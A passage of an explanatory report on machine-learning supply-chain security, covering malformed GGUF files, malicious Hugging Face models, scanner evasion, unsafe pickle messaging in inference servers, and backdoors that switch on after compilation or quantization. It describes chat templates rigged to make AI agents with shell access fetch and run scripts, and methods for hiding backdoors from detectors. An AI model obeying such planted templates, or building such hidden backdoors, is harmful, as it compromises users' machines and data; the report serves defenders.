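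Safetensors and GGUF avoid pickle's problem because neither format has an instruction for calling a function. Both store each tensor as numbers, along with its name, number format, dimensions and the position of its data. A GGUF file, the usual choice for running language models on personal computers, also contains the tokenizer and chat template.

The program that reads the file, called a parser, must still check the description against the data. Take a tensor with *n*₁ rows and *n*₂ columns, *b* bytes per number, and data starting at position *p*. The parser must confirm that

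*p* + *n*₁ × *n*₂ × *b* ≤ length of the file

A tensor of 4,096 by 4,096 two-byte numbers takes up about 33.6 megabytes. If the file ends after one megabyte and the parser doesn't check the tensor's described size against the file's length, it may read more than 32 megabytes of whatever lies next in memory. Even with that check, if multiplying the dimensions gives a number larger than the program can store, the result can wrap around to a small number and pass.

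Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own machines, failed to make this check when converting an uploaded GGUF file to a quantized version, which stores each weight with fewer bits. OSV's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) describes the flaw, which affected all versions before 0.17.1. If the file listed more data than it contained, Ollama read past the end of its buffer into the heap, where a running program keeps much of its working data. It then wrote what it found there into the new model as if it were weights. An attacker could use Ollama's publishing function to send this model to another server and recover the data from it. The leaked memory could include passwords for other services, the operator's instructions to the model and other users' conversations.

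The attack ran no foreign code, so a defence that looks for malicious programs would have found nothing. Ollama is written largely in Go, a language that normally stops a program from reading outside an array. However, The Hacker News reports that the conversion used a Go package called "unsafe", which bypasses this protection. Cyera, the company that found the flaw, reports in its advisory *Bleeding Llama* (2026) that the patch compares each tensor's element count with the actual buffer size before conversion starts.

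Ollama has no authentication of its own, so an attacker who could reach the server did not need to log in. According to the official CVE text, Ollama by default accepts connections only from the same computer, but many operators use a documented setting that opens it to others. Cyera disagrees, saying that Ollama accepts connections from any network by default. Either way, many servers were exposed, about 300,000 by Cyera's estimate. Cyera advises operators of exposed servers to install the update and replace any keys that were in memory, since the update cannot undo an earlier leak.

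### Malicious models on public hubs

A correct parser doesn't help if the harmful part of a file is text that the model is supposed to read. In November 2026, a security researcher named Düzgün examined 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads between them. The Russian news report *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) describes two methods. In the first, the attackers appended a Windows program to a GGUF file, after the weights. Software that loads GGUF files ignores this part, so the model worked normally. The attackers also changed the chat template so that every answer began with a command that would extract and start the program. The program could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures with the webcam, but only if the user ran the command. The second method, used in three other repositories,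 didn't involve an appended program. Their chat templates were written to make AI agents with command-line access download and run a script themselves.

According to 黃's Hong Kong report, *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, the attackers first published clean models and changed the template only after enough people had downloaded them. Hugging Face had removed all five repositories by 29 November. The same report notes that safetensors does not allow extra data at the end of a file, but models in that format also depend on separate configuration files, so an attacker could still alter the template.

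Other surveys have found malicious models more often, largely because they looked for different things. Ali and Case tested 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026. They loaded and ran each one in a separate process and recorded its system calls, which are requests to the operating-system kernel, such as to open a file or a network connection. A normal load can produce thousands of these calls, so their tool, ModelShield, traces each call back to the model operation that caused it. All 41 malicious models they found were among the 105,000 from Hugging Face, a rate of about one in 2,600. They describe two of the 41 as real-world malware. One of these opened a connection that let an attacker control the victim's machine, and it was downloaded 108 times in the three days before its discovery. An earlier study they cite found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000,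 or about one in 7,700.

The number of victims is harder to estimate. In May 2026, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* exposed a repository that imitated an OpenAI release and contained a password-stealing program. The repository had reached about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, but HiddenLayer considered this number "almost certainly artificially inflated", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*. Users also had to run a script themselves to be infected, and nobody knows how many did.

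### What scanners miss

Hugging Face scans uploaded models with several tools. Most scanners for model files read the pickle's instructions without running the file, and compare the functions named there with a list of forbidden or approved ones. Ali and Case ran four such scanners and ModelShield on an existing test collection, then ran the same four scanners on the 41 models from their own survey.

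| Tool | Malicious test files missed (of 84) | Harmless test files flagged (of 252) | Share of the 41 survey models detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 9 | 16 | 29% |
| PickleScan | 5 | 16 | 56% |
| Fickling | 82 | 252 | 80% |
| ModelAudit | 2 | 91 | 93% |
| ModelShield | 37 | 0 | 100%, because it selected them |

ModelScan and PickleScan did well on the test collection but much worse on recent uploads, which often used functions missing from their lists or file types they could not open. Fickling did better on the recent uploads than on the test collection, because it handled plain pickles well but could not read the collection's PyTorch archives. ModelShield missed 37 test files, but 23 of them did nothing harmful when it ran them (some just printed a message, for example). Others needed Windows or software that the test machine lacked.

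The 41 models are probably an undercount. On a subset of 10,000 models, the four conventional scanners together flagged 565, and manual inspection confirmed eight as malicious. ModelShield had missed three of the eight. The other 557 alarms were false, and larger counts of "suspicious" files may have the same problem. InstaTunnel's *Model Weight "Mirror Squatting"* (2026), a blog post, repeats a count by the security company Protect AI of 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious issues" in 4.47 million model versions. If most of those were also false alarms, the count is a poor measure of the number of attacks.

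Scanners miss some malicious models because they read the file differently from the loader. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two malicious models that apparently stayed online for more than eight months. Their pickles were deliberately broken partway through. PickleScan reported an error at the break and did not flag the dangerous function before it. Python carries out a pickle's instructions in order, so a loader would have called that function before reaching the break. Hugging Face removed the models and improved the scanner's handling of broken files.

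Attackers can also test their files against public scanners before uploading them. Pradhan and colleagues built 3,000 harmful models to avoid detection, and PickleScan and ModelScan found none. Fickling flagged all 3,000, but it also flagged 2,834 of 3,000 ordinary models, which makes its alarms almost useless. ModelTracer, which runs the models and observes their behaviour, found 2,681 of the harmful ones with no false alarms. When the researchers uploaded samples to Hugging Face, one type of attack got past all five scanners in use there. These rates apply to attacks designed to evade scanners, and cruder attacks are easier to catch.

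Running a model under observation is therefore the more promising method, though it too can miss code that waits for a particular date or input. Observation must also continue after loading, because 19 of the 41 models found by Ali and Case acted only when run. The time needed is moderate, with a median of 12.3 seconds per model.

An operator can also limit the damage from a malicious file without detecting it. Pluto Security recommends treating every model load as if it might run code, whatever the safety settings, and loading models in an isolated process without important credentials or outgoing network access. Malicious code in such a process can steal little and has no easy way to send it out. Someone who has to use a pickle file can load it there once, save the weights as safetensors and use only the new file afterwards.

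### Signing models

A cryptographic signature lets a user check where a model came from and whether anyone has changed it. The publisher computes a hash of the files, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the input changes. Finding different files with the same hash is infeasible. The publisher then uses a private key to turn the hash into a signature. The user computes the hash of the downloaded copy and checks it against the signature with the publisher's public key. If the check succeeds, the holder of the private key signed exactly these files.

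A valid signature does not prove that the files are safe, because an attacker can sign a malicious pickle as easily as anyone else. The check is useful only if the user knows whose key to expect. A user who accepted any valid signature could still have installed the imitation of OpenAI's release, which a check for OpenAI's own key would have rejected.

Signatures would also not have stopped the attackers who published clean models and changed the templates later, because they controlled both versions and could have signed both. Recording the hash of a reviewed version and refusing to load any other would protect users against such a change.

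A signature also protects only the files it covers. If a publisher signs only the weights, an attacker who gains access to the repository can still change the configuration, tokenizer or chat template. The software that loads the model needs its own protection, since attackers can compromise software packages. With CVE-2026-4372, even valid signatures on every file in the model's folder would not have helped, because the malicious code was in a different repository and the library fetched it only during loading.

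## Vulnerabilities in frameworks and inference servers

The framework layer reads every image, sound file and message that arrives with a request. A bug in the code that reads them can give an attacker as much control over the machine as a malicious model file would, even if the model itself comes from an honest supplier.

### Memory bugs in the early frameworks

In 2017, Xiao and colleagues examined three popular frameworks, Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch. TensorFlow had more than 887,000 lines of code, Torch more than 590,000 and Caffe more than 127,000. TensorFlow also relied on 97 outside Python modules, Torch on 48 outside Lua modules and Caffe on 137 outside libraries. The researchers found several dozen flaws, 15 of which received CVE numbers. All 15 were in these outside packages, so a review of the frameworks' own code would have missed them. Eleven were in OpenCV, a library that reads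 and processes images.

Twelve of the 15 vulnerabilities could crash a program or make it hang. For example, a loop in the numerical library NumPy never ended when given an empty list, so a specially made sound file could hang a sample TensorFlow program that classifies city noises. Other bugs were more serious. OpenCV reserved 1,024 bytes for the colour table of a BMP image but took the number of colours from the file without checking it. If that number was too high, OpenCV wrote past the end of the reserved space. The researchers used this flaw to take remote control of a machine running a sample Caffe program.

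Memory bugs can also change a classification without an adversarial example. If a classifier has stored scores of 0.9 for "stop sign" and 0.1 for "speed limit" in memory, an attacker who can write to those two addresses can swap the numbers. An attacker who controls the order in which the program runs can skip the network altogether. Training the network to resist adversarial examples does not help in either case, because the wrong result does not come from the network's own computation. Xiao and colleagues describe a bug in OpenCV that could permit such a write. They demonstrated the hang and the takeover, but present the wrong classification only as a possibility. The attack is also difficult because a program decodes an image before classifying it, so the attacker would have to change something that the network does not overwrite afterwards, such as the list of label names.

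### Why fuzzing finds little inside a model

The researchers found these bugs largely by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of malformed inputs until something fails. Many fuzzers use code coverage to choose inputs. They record which parts of the program each input reaches, keep the inputs that reach new parts, and alter those further. This works well on an image decoder because different values in the file's header lead to different branches of the code.

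Coverage-guided fuzzing works badly on the network itself. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a classifier for handwritten digits, in which almost every image follows the same path through the program because all images pass through the same layers. Suppose one line divides by *a* − *b*, where *a* and *b* are values computed from the image. The line runs for every image but fails only when *a* equals *b*. The first image already covers the line, so the fuzzer does not favor later images that bring *a* and *b* closer together.

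A better approach is to test each operation separately with unusual number types and tensor sizes, which do affect the path through the code. IvySyn, a tool mentioned in *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2024), does roughly this. It finds the code of individual operations, fuzzes it with inputs of suitable types, and writes a program that passes the harmful input down from the framework's public interface. The last step matters because a bug that no user can reach is not much of a security risk. Some bugs also depend on the hardware. Lai and colleagues describe one that could crash PyTorch at random on a machine with GPUs of unequal power, which tests on a single-GPU machine would never reveal.

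### Counting vulnerabilities

Lai and colleagues counted 3,049 vulnerabilities in five projects up to 10 January 2023: 2,154 in TensorFlow, 563 in OpenCV, 217 in PyTorch, 70 in Caffe and 45 in Keras. They started with 443 official CVEs and more than 10,000 code changes found by searching for words such as "crash" and "overflow". Two of them then reviewed the results by hand. Poor control of resources such as memory and tensors caused about 950 of the vulnerabilities, and faulty calculations, including division by zero, caused 418.

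Most of the 3,049 therefore never received a CVE number, and many may be ordinary bugs that no attacker could exploit. CVE counts are no better as a measure of safety. TensorFlow had 407 CVEs at the time and PyTorch had one, but TensorFlow was the only one of the five projects that maintained its own security advisories. The difference probably reflects reporting more than code quality.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2025 or 2026, but the records of individual products suggest that researchers are now finding many flaws in inference servers and the tools around them. vuln.today's *Lmcache* lists six CVEs from 2026 for LMCache, a program that stores and shares the KV cache for servers such as vLLM. Five of them appeared on 7 October. SGLang, another open-source inference server, received at least seven CVEs in 2026. These counts also depend on how many people are looking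 for flaws.

### How an inference server is built

An inference server usually consists of several processes. The front end receives requests over the web, checks the user's key if the operator requires one, and prepares the text and images for the model. The scheduler passes requests in rounds to workers, often one per GPU, which run the model. These processes send each other requests, results and instructions, often through a messaging library called ZeroMQ.

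The sender turns each message into bytes, and the receiver deserialises it, turning the bytes back into an object. Many Python servers have used pickle for this, which lets whoever writes a message run code on the receiver, just as the author of a pickled model file can run code on the machine that loads it.

That is fairly safe as long as the messages stay within one machine, but large services use several. vLLM can spread a model over GPUs in different machines and share the KV cache between them, according to Red Hat's *RHSB-2025-001 vLLM Distributed KV cache features*. Other servers put prefill and decode on separate machines. The internal channels then become network ports. Developers built the front end to handle requests from untrusted users, but they often expected only other parts of the server to connect to the internal ports, so they didn't check who was sending the messages.

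### Internal ports without authentication

LMCache has a management interface meant for internal use. In multi-process mode, versions up to 0.5.5 opened it on all of the machine's network connections without requiring a password. According to vuln.today, anyone who could reach it could read passwords and keys from the program's settings, delete cached data, or change quotas so that the server discarded other tenants' data.

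Operators sometimes leave such a port open despite trying to close it. vLLM let them assign a private address to the channel that moves the KV cache between machines, and its documentation told them to keep this channel on a secured network. vLLM passed the address to TCPStore, a PyTorch component through which processes coordinate, and relied on TCPStore to listen only on that address, which PyTorch had never guaranteed. As Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-53636* explains, TCPStore listened on all network interfaces whatever address it received, and used the address only for its own outgoing connections. An operator who followed the documentation could therefore still expose a port that accepted pickles. The flaw affected only certain multi-machine set-ups, not the default one. PyTorch's developers told vLLM's that this behaviour was intentional. vLLM then forced the port onto the private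 address, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* lists version 0.8.5 as fixed.

### Untrusted data that runs as code

The most serious of the LMCache flaws, CVE-2026-105192, let an attacker who could reach LMCache's port run any code without logging in. LMCache's messages used msgpack, a plain data format that security advisories often recommend as a replacement for pickle. But LMCache also allowed these messages to include a special field containing a pickle, which can run code when it is unpacked. LMCache unpacked this field before its request-handling code had looked at the message. By default, only programs on the same machine can reach the port, so the flaw threatened operators who had opened it to connect several machines.

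The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported in October that the flaw had no fix. By 16 October, OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) listed the affected versions as 0.3.9 up to but not including 0.5.6, which implies that 0.5.6 fixes it. vuln.today lists a patch for this flaw but not for the four others published the same day.

LMDeploy, another inference server, checked whether a message was of the expected type only after unpickling it, according to VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization*. Any code in the pickle had already run by then. Version 0.16.0 fixed this by replacing pickle with JSON, a text format that contains only data. HOL's *CVE-2026-76850* argues that adding a login to the port would not have been enough, because a web request could set which machine LMDeploy connected to. LMDeploy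 would then have logged in to the attacker's machine and accepted pickles from it.

Data can also become code without pickle. SGLang has a debugging tool that saves intermediate values from the model. Users select which values to save by sending a filter, a short expression that SGLang evaluated as Python code. Its developers had limited what the expression could use, but one of the permitted functions gave access to the rest of Python. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026), an attacker could send a filter without logging in, and the code would run in the scheduler the next time the model processed a request. The attack works only if the operator has turned on the debugging port. Similarly, in one of the other LMCache flaws, an interface for running scripts blocked imports of further Python modules, but an object that LMCache made available to the scripts provided a way around the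 block. Both cases suggest that restricting Python from within Python is a weak defence, and that such tools should either accept a small fixed set of filters or run in a separate process with few permissions.

### Missing bounds checks

Python normally prevents a program from reading or writing outside an object's memory. The C and C++ code underneath it usually doesn't, and neither does llama.cpp, a widely used C and C++ program for running language models on one's own hardware. Its optional remote procedure call (RPC) server lets one machine ask another to carry out operations using the second machine's memory and processors.

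One such operation copies data from one tensor to another. The server should first check that the destination lies within the memory reserved for it, but it skipped this check if the destination tensor had no elements, perhaps because a tensor of size zero seems to need no space. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, explains that the copy could then write outside the reserved memory, and that the server also exposed the addresses of its buffers to clients, which let an attacker choose where to write. The server has no login. An attacker could crash it or, with more skill, take control of the machine. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) lists no known attacks or public exploit code.

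The project's documentation had called the RPC server "fragile and insecure" and warned users to keep it off open networks. The warning may explain why some of the server's flaws received little attention. Intruder's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026) describes a flaw from August in the function that rebuilds tensors from messages. An earlier fix had added a check for a missing buffer but not for invalid operations, and GitHub automatically closed the report because nobody had responded.

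Exploiting the vLLM flaw required two bugs in different packages. Operating systems load each program at random addresses, so an attacker who can overwrite memory has to guess where anything is. If a user sent vLLM a broken image, the image library produced an error message that included a memory address, and vLLM returned the message to the user. *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, states that this leak reduced the possibilities from about 4 billion to about 8. The attacker could combine the leaked address with an overflow in the JPEG2000 image decoder used by OpenCV and FFmpeg, a video library, to run code on the server.

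GitLab notes that servers without a video model were not affected, but that an attacker could reach the flaw before the server checked any API key. Like the 2017 attacks, this one relies on an untrusted image, a decoder in an outside package, and an unchecked length.

Version 0.14.1 closed this route, but the address leak came back. vLLM's developers wrote a function that removes addresses from error messages and applied it to the OpenAI-compatible interface. Six days later they added an Anthropic-compatible interface that returned error messages without using the function. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3408* (2026), two further additions, in March and May, had the same omission, which was still present in five places on 26 May. The advisory lists versions up to 0.23.0 as affected and links to a later fix. The leak is rated medium in severity because an attacker needs a second bug to exploit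 it. The advisory recommends cleaning all outgoing error messages at one central point, so that developers don't have to remember to do it for each new interface.

| Flaw | Cause | Needed for an attack | Affected versions | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, CVE-2026-22778 | Leaked address and an overflow in an image decoder | A video model on the server | 0.8.3 to before 0.14.1 | 0.14.1, with a later fix for the remaining leaks |
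| LMCache, CVE-2026-105192 | Pickles accepted without a login | A port open to other machines | 0.3.9 to before 0.5.6 | 0.5.6 |
| SGLang, CVE-2026-111391 | Filter text evaluated as code | The debugging port turned on | 0.5.10 to 0.5.22 | No fixed version listed on 16 October 2026 |
| llama.cpp, CVE-2026-137567 | Bounds check skipped for empty tensors | The RPC server running and reachable | b11450 to before b12658 | b12658, released on 24 November 2026 |

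### Copied code

The same flaw often appears in several servers because developers copy code from one another. In 2024, the security company Oligo found that Meta's Llama Stack received ZeroMQ messages with a convenience function that unpickles whatever arrives. Oligo's report *ShadowMQ* describes nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with a comment saying it was adapted from vLLM, and Modular had borrowed code from both projects.

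A fix in one project does not reach the other projects that copied its code. Meta replaced pickle with JSON in October 2024, but vLLM and NVIDIA fixed their versions only in May 2025 and Modular in June. Modular switched to msgpack, while NVIDIA kept pickle and added an HMAC, an authentication code that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. The receiver recomputes the HMAC and rejects the message if the two differ. This blocks senders who lack the key, but an attacker who obtains it can still send malicious pickles. Separate CVE numbers make the problem harder to track, because a tool that warns about a vulnerable version of vLLM will not detect the same lines in another product.

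SGLang's record suggests how long such a flaw can last. In 2025, Oligo considered SGLang's fixes incomplete. In March 2026, the CERT Coordination Center, which coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities, published two more cases in which parts of SGLang accepted pickles without a login, along with a third flaw in a script for replaying crash records. Version 0.5.10 fixed all three. In July, the CERT Coordination Center's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) described another port with the same flaw, for which there was no patch. The maintainers had begun to replace pickle with msgpack, but the setting that allows pickle messages was still on by default.

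CipherWatch's *KTransformers AI Inference Framework Exposes Unauthenticated RCE via Pickle Deserialization* (2026) reports the same combination of ZeroMQ and pickle in the scheduler of another server, KTransformers. But LightLLM received pickled data through WebSockets instead of ZeroMQ, according to Aqua Security's *CVE-2026-26220* (2026), so its developers may well have made the mistake independently rather than copied it. Pickle is the easiest way to send a Python object, and a developer who expects only trusted machines on the network has little reason to choose anything else.

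Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ ports open to the internet. Many kinds of software use ZeroMQ, and Oligo identified only some of the ports as belonging to inference servers, so the number of vulnerable servers is unknown.

### Compromised packages

A developer can also introduce an attacker's code by installing an ordinary package. Most Python packages come from the Python Package Index (PyPI), and installing one usually also installs its dependencies and their dependencies. All of this code normally runs with the permissions of the program that uses it.

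LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that gives an organisation's programs a single interface to many companies' models. It stores the organisation's keys for all of them, which makes it an attractive target. In March 2026, a group called TeamPCP attacked its supply chain, and malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026). Checking for misspelled names and unknown publishers would not have exposed these versions, because they appeared under the real package's name in its usual place.

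Dependencies that contain no malicious code can also make a program vulnerable. LiteLLM's function for testing connections to outside tools ran whatever program the test settings named, so any user with a valid key could run commands on the server. Researchers at Horizon3.ai then found that a flaw in Starlette, the package LiteLLM uses to handle web requests, let attackers bypass the key check. Together, the two flaws let anyone who could reach the server run commands on it. CISA confirmed in June that attackers were exploiting the LiteLLM flaw, but nobody has confirmed that they used the Starlette flaw with it.

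In October, Check Point reported two more flaws in LiteLLM, one of them a missing permission check. A manager at Black Duck, another security company, called them "familiar application security failures" (Infosecurity Magazine, *Warning Over High-Risk Security Vulnerabilities*). Most flaws in this layer fit that description and have little to do with machine learning.

### What isolation, least privilege and pinning would have stopped

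Network isolation would have prevented outsiders from using the LMCache, SGLang and llama.cpp flaws. The operator puts the internal ports on a private network that only the server's own machines can reach, which does not require knowing about a flaw beforehand. The TCPStore case is a reason to check which ports are open instead of trusting the settings. Blocking outgoing connections to unknown machines would also have stopped the attack on LMDeploy that required the server to connect to the attacker. Isolation is much weaker against someone who already controls a machine inside the network, and Faisal warns that the internal networks around llama.cpp's RPC servers are often larger than operators realise. Isolation would not have stopped the attack on vLLM, because a public image service has to accept images from strangers.

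Giving each program only the permissions it needs, a principle called least privilege, would have reduced the damage from these attacks, though it would not have prevented any of them. LMCache's official container images run as root, the most powerful account on a Linux system, although storing a cache hardly requires that. A server could decode images in a separate process with no access to keys or other users' prompts, so that an overflow in the decoder would gain an attacker little. But some programs need valuable data to do their work, so an attacker who takes over LiteLLM still gets the keys it uses, and one who takes over a worker gets the prompts it is processing.

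Dependency pinning fixes the exact version of every package, preferably along with its hash, so that installation fails if the file has changed. A LiteLLM user who had pinned a version from before March 2026 would not have received the malicious versions through an automatic update. But pinning also delays security fixes. The same user would have needed to move to LiteLLM 1.83.7 to fix the vulnerability that attackers were exploiting in June, and to Starlette 1.0.1 to fix the one behind it. Sometimes there is no good version to pin. SGLang 0.5.10 fixed the three flaws published in March but was also the first version with the vulnerable debugging filter, and in mid-October no later release was listed as fixed. Until one appeared, operators had to keep the debugging port turned off.

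## How compilers and reduced precision change a model

Even on fully patched servers, the deployed model can differ slightly from the one its developers tested. Compilers rearrange a model's calculations, quantization rounds its weights, and inference servers group requests in ways that affect the arithmetic. The differences are usually harmless, but researchers have built models that behave well in their original form and misbehave after one of these routine steps. Similar faults have also occurred by accident.

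### What a deep learning compiler does

A deep learning compiler turns a model written for a framework such as PyTorch into a fast program for a particular chip. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages. The front end represents the model as a computational graph and simplifies it in ways that help on any chip. The back end then generates code tailored to one kind of hardware, for example by dividing the work among its cores.

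One of the most useful simplifications is operator fusion. Suppose a GPU uses separate kernels for a multiplication, an addition and an activation function (a simple non-linear step, such as replacing negative numbers with zero). It then has to write each intermediate result to memory and read it back. A fused kernel does everything in one pass. The compiler can also calculate in advance whatever doesn't depend on the input. In a small example from Chen and colleagues, a compiler replaced the first of these formulas with the second:

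((0.1*x* + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0

0.1*x* + 0.2

The two formulas are algebraically equal, but a computer rounds after every operation. The first formula has more operations, so the results can differ in their last digits.

The order of additions matters too. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, which means that around 100,000,000 only every eighth whole number exists. The sum 100,000,001 therefore rounds back to 100,000,000, and

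(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result, and both results are correct under the rules of 32-bit arithmetic. Neural networks consist largely of long sums, which a chip with many cores splits into parts and adds up separately, so the order can change from one chip to another. *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels* (2026) describes a driving simulator whose code reproduced a published file of labels almost perfectly on one generation of Intel processors. On a newer generation, none of the 4,992 entries matched exactly, because a numerical library selected different code for the newer chip.

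### Three meanings of "the same model"

Chen and colleagues define three ways a compiled model *C* can be equivalent to the original model *M*. For an input *x*, *M*(*x*) and *C*(*x*) are the lists of scores that the two models give to the possible labels.

1. Semantic equivalence: the scores are identical for every possible input, so *M*(*x*) = *C*(*x*).
2. Decision equivalence: the same label gets the highest score for every possible input, though the scores may differ.
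3. Observable decision equivalence: the same label gets the highest score for every input in a finite test set.

One study compiled three image classifiers with three compilers, for a CPU and for a GPU, and ran 100 test images through each version. In all 18 combinations, the scores differed from the original model's by less than a millionth, and the labels always matched. The compiled models therefore had observable decision equivalence with the originals, but not semantic equivalence. No test can establish full decision equivalence, because there are far too many possible images to try.

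### A backdoor that compilation switches on

An attacker can plant a backdoor that is triggered only by inputs nobody tests. Chen and colleagues built image classifiers in which a small trigger patch had no effect before compilation but activated the backdoor afterwards. In their scenario, the attacker publishes a model on a site such as Hugging Face. The victim checks the model, finds nothing wrong, compiles it with an official, unmodified compiler and puts it to use.

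The attack has to amplify a difference of less than a millionth. Many activation functions output zero for any number below a threshold and subtract the threshold from any number above it. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the trigger brings a value to 0.4999999 in the original model and 0.5000001 in the compiled one. The original passes on zero, which stays zero when later layers multiply it, but the compiled model passes on 0.0000001, which they can multiply into a large number. The attacker chooses the trigger and the threshold so that a nonzero value gets through only if the trigger is present and the model has been compiled, then trains the later layers to output the attacker's label when that happens.

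The main experiments covered six networks, three compilers (PyTorch's own, Apache TVM and ONNX Runtime) and two hardware platforms (an Intel Xeon CPU and an NVIDIA RTX 6000 GPU). The table shows how many images with the trigger received the attacker's label. Each range covers the six combinations of compiler and hardware.

| Network | Image set (number of labels) | Before compilation | After compilation |
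|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | CIFAR-10 (10) | 10.39–10.80% | 100% |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 (10) | 9.74–9.98% | 100% |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-100 (100) | 1.26–1.45% | 99.99–100% |
| VGG19 | CIFAR-100 (100) | 0.97–1.05% | 99.94–99.98% |
| ResNet34 | TinyImageNet (200) | 0.59–1.86% | 99.88–100% |
| ResNeXt29 | TinyImageNet (200) | 0.60–1.07% | 96.64–100% |

The success rates before compilation are close to chance. The abstract gives a success rate of 100% after compilation, which is slightly too high, since ResNeXt29 stayed just below 97% in four of its six combinations. On clean images, the compiled and original versions agreed at least 99.91% of the time. The backdoored models were up to three percentage points less accurate than clean ones, but a user would notice this only with a clean model for comparison.

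Chen and colleagues also ran four backdoor detectors, Neural Cleanse, SCAn, MM-BD and STRIP, on the models before compilation. The detectors rated these models much like clean ones, while an ordinary backdoored model stood out. The trigger had no effect on the uncompiled models, so the detectors had little to detect. Scanning the compiled version is harder because it is typically a stripped-down program that can't calculate gradients, which trigger inversion methods such as Neural Cleanse normally need.

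The attack also worked with two other compilers, TensorRT and one based on MLIR, and on two language models that classify text. It is less reliable if the attacker doesn't know which compiler the victim will use, because a backdoor prepared for one combination of compiler and hardware worked on only some of the others. An attacker who does know can use this difference to hide the backdoor better. In one model, the trigger worked 99.79% of the time when PyTorch's compiler had compiled the model for a GPU, but only about as often as chance in the other five combinations.

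Fine-tuning the downloaded model before compiling it weakened the backdoor but did not fully remove its effect. In three networks, the backdoor's success rate fell from about 100% to 24%, 18% and 5%, compared with 10%, 10% and 1% for clean models.

Other attacks rely on the chip instead of the compiler. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) describes image models that behave differently on different NVIDIA GPUs. For some of them, turning on the feature that divides a single A100 GPU among several tenants was enough to change the behavior. *FloatDoor* (2026) extends the idea to language models. Its training amplifies the numerical differences between platforms until the model can detect its platform from any input, so the attacker doesn't need inputs close to the model's decision boundary.

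### Natural triggers in popular models

Chen and colleagues then looked for similar behaviour in models that nobody had tampered with. They took 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face and compiled them with PyTorch's compiler for a GPU. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the two highest scores before compilation, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ the amounts that compilation adds to them. The runner-up overtakes the leader only if

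*d*₂ − *d*₁ > *s*₁ − *s*₂

Compilation can change the model's prediction only if it shifts scores relative to each other by more than the gap between the two highest. If it changes each score by at most a millionth, that gap has to be smaller than two millionths.

The researchers adjusted images until the model's two highest scores were almost tied, then checked whether compilation changed the label. If it did, they replaced as many pixels with random values as they could while compilation still changed the label at least 80% of the time. They call the remaining pixels a natural trigger, and they found such a trigger in 31 of the 100 models.

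This result proves that compilation can change the decisions of real, widely used models, but it is much weaker evidence of a practical danger. The triggers came from a deliberate search with access to the weights, and they were large. In one example the researchers could randomise 25,373 pixels, about half of an image of the usual 224 by 224 size. The label also changes only to one that the original model gave almost the same probability, so the attacker has little choice of outcome. Someone who controls half the pixels of an image could do far more with an ordinary adversarial example.

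Such changes seem to be rare on natural inputs. *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels* cites a 2023 study by Schlögl and colleagues that compared 75 platforms and found that numerical deviations rarely changed a label. Planted backdoors are more serious, because the attacker can choose the target label and make the trigger work on nearly every image.

### Quantization and the models that share a rounded version

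Quantization changes the weights far more than compilation does. In its simplest form, it rounds every weight *w* to the nearest point on a grid with spacing *s*:

*ŵ* = *s* × round(*w*/*s*)

If quantization rounds weights to a grid with a spacing of 0.1, the weights 0.26, 0.30 and 0.34 all become 0.3. A 16-bit format has 65,536 bit patterns and a 4-bit format has 16, so on average about 4,000 16-bit patterns round to each 4-bit one. For two weights, about 17 million pairs of 16-bit patterns round to each 4-bit pair. A model has millions or billions of weights, so an enormous number of different full-precision models have the same quantized version.

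A quantized model may behave differently from the full-precision original. Changing one weight from 0.30 to 0.34 may have little effect, but small changes to many weights can add up, just as small changes to many pixels do in an adversarial example. An attacker can first train a model to misbehave, then work out how far each weight can move and still round to the same value. The attacker then trains the full-precision model to behave well while keeping the weights within these limits. When the victim quantizes the model, rounding undoes this further training and the misbehaviour returns.

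*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two translation models with about 1.2 and 1.3 billion weights. The planted behaviour was to swap friend and enemy when translating military messages from English into Ukrainian. The models made no measured swaps at 16 bits, but after quantization they did so in up to 85.02% of cases. The messages were synthetic, and the researchers acknowledge that their regular wording may have made the swap easier to learn. The experiment shows that the attack is feasible, but its success on real radio traffic remains unknown.

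This backdoor, unlike the compilation backdoor, needs no trigger in the input because quantization itself activates it. How well it worked under a different quantization method depended on the method and the model, and the number of bits alone did not predict the result. An outsider who publishes a model can't know which method each user will choose, but can prepare for the common defaults.

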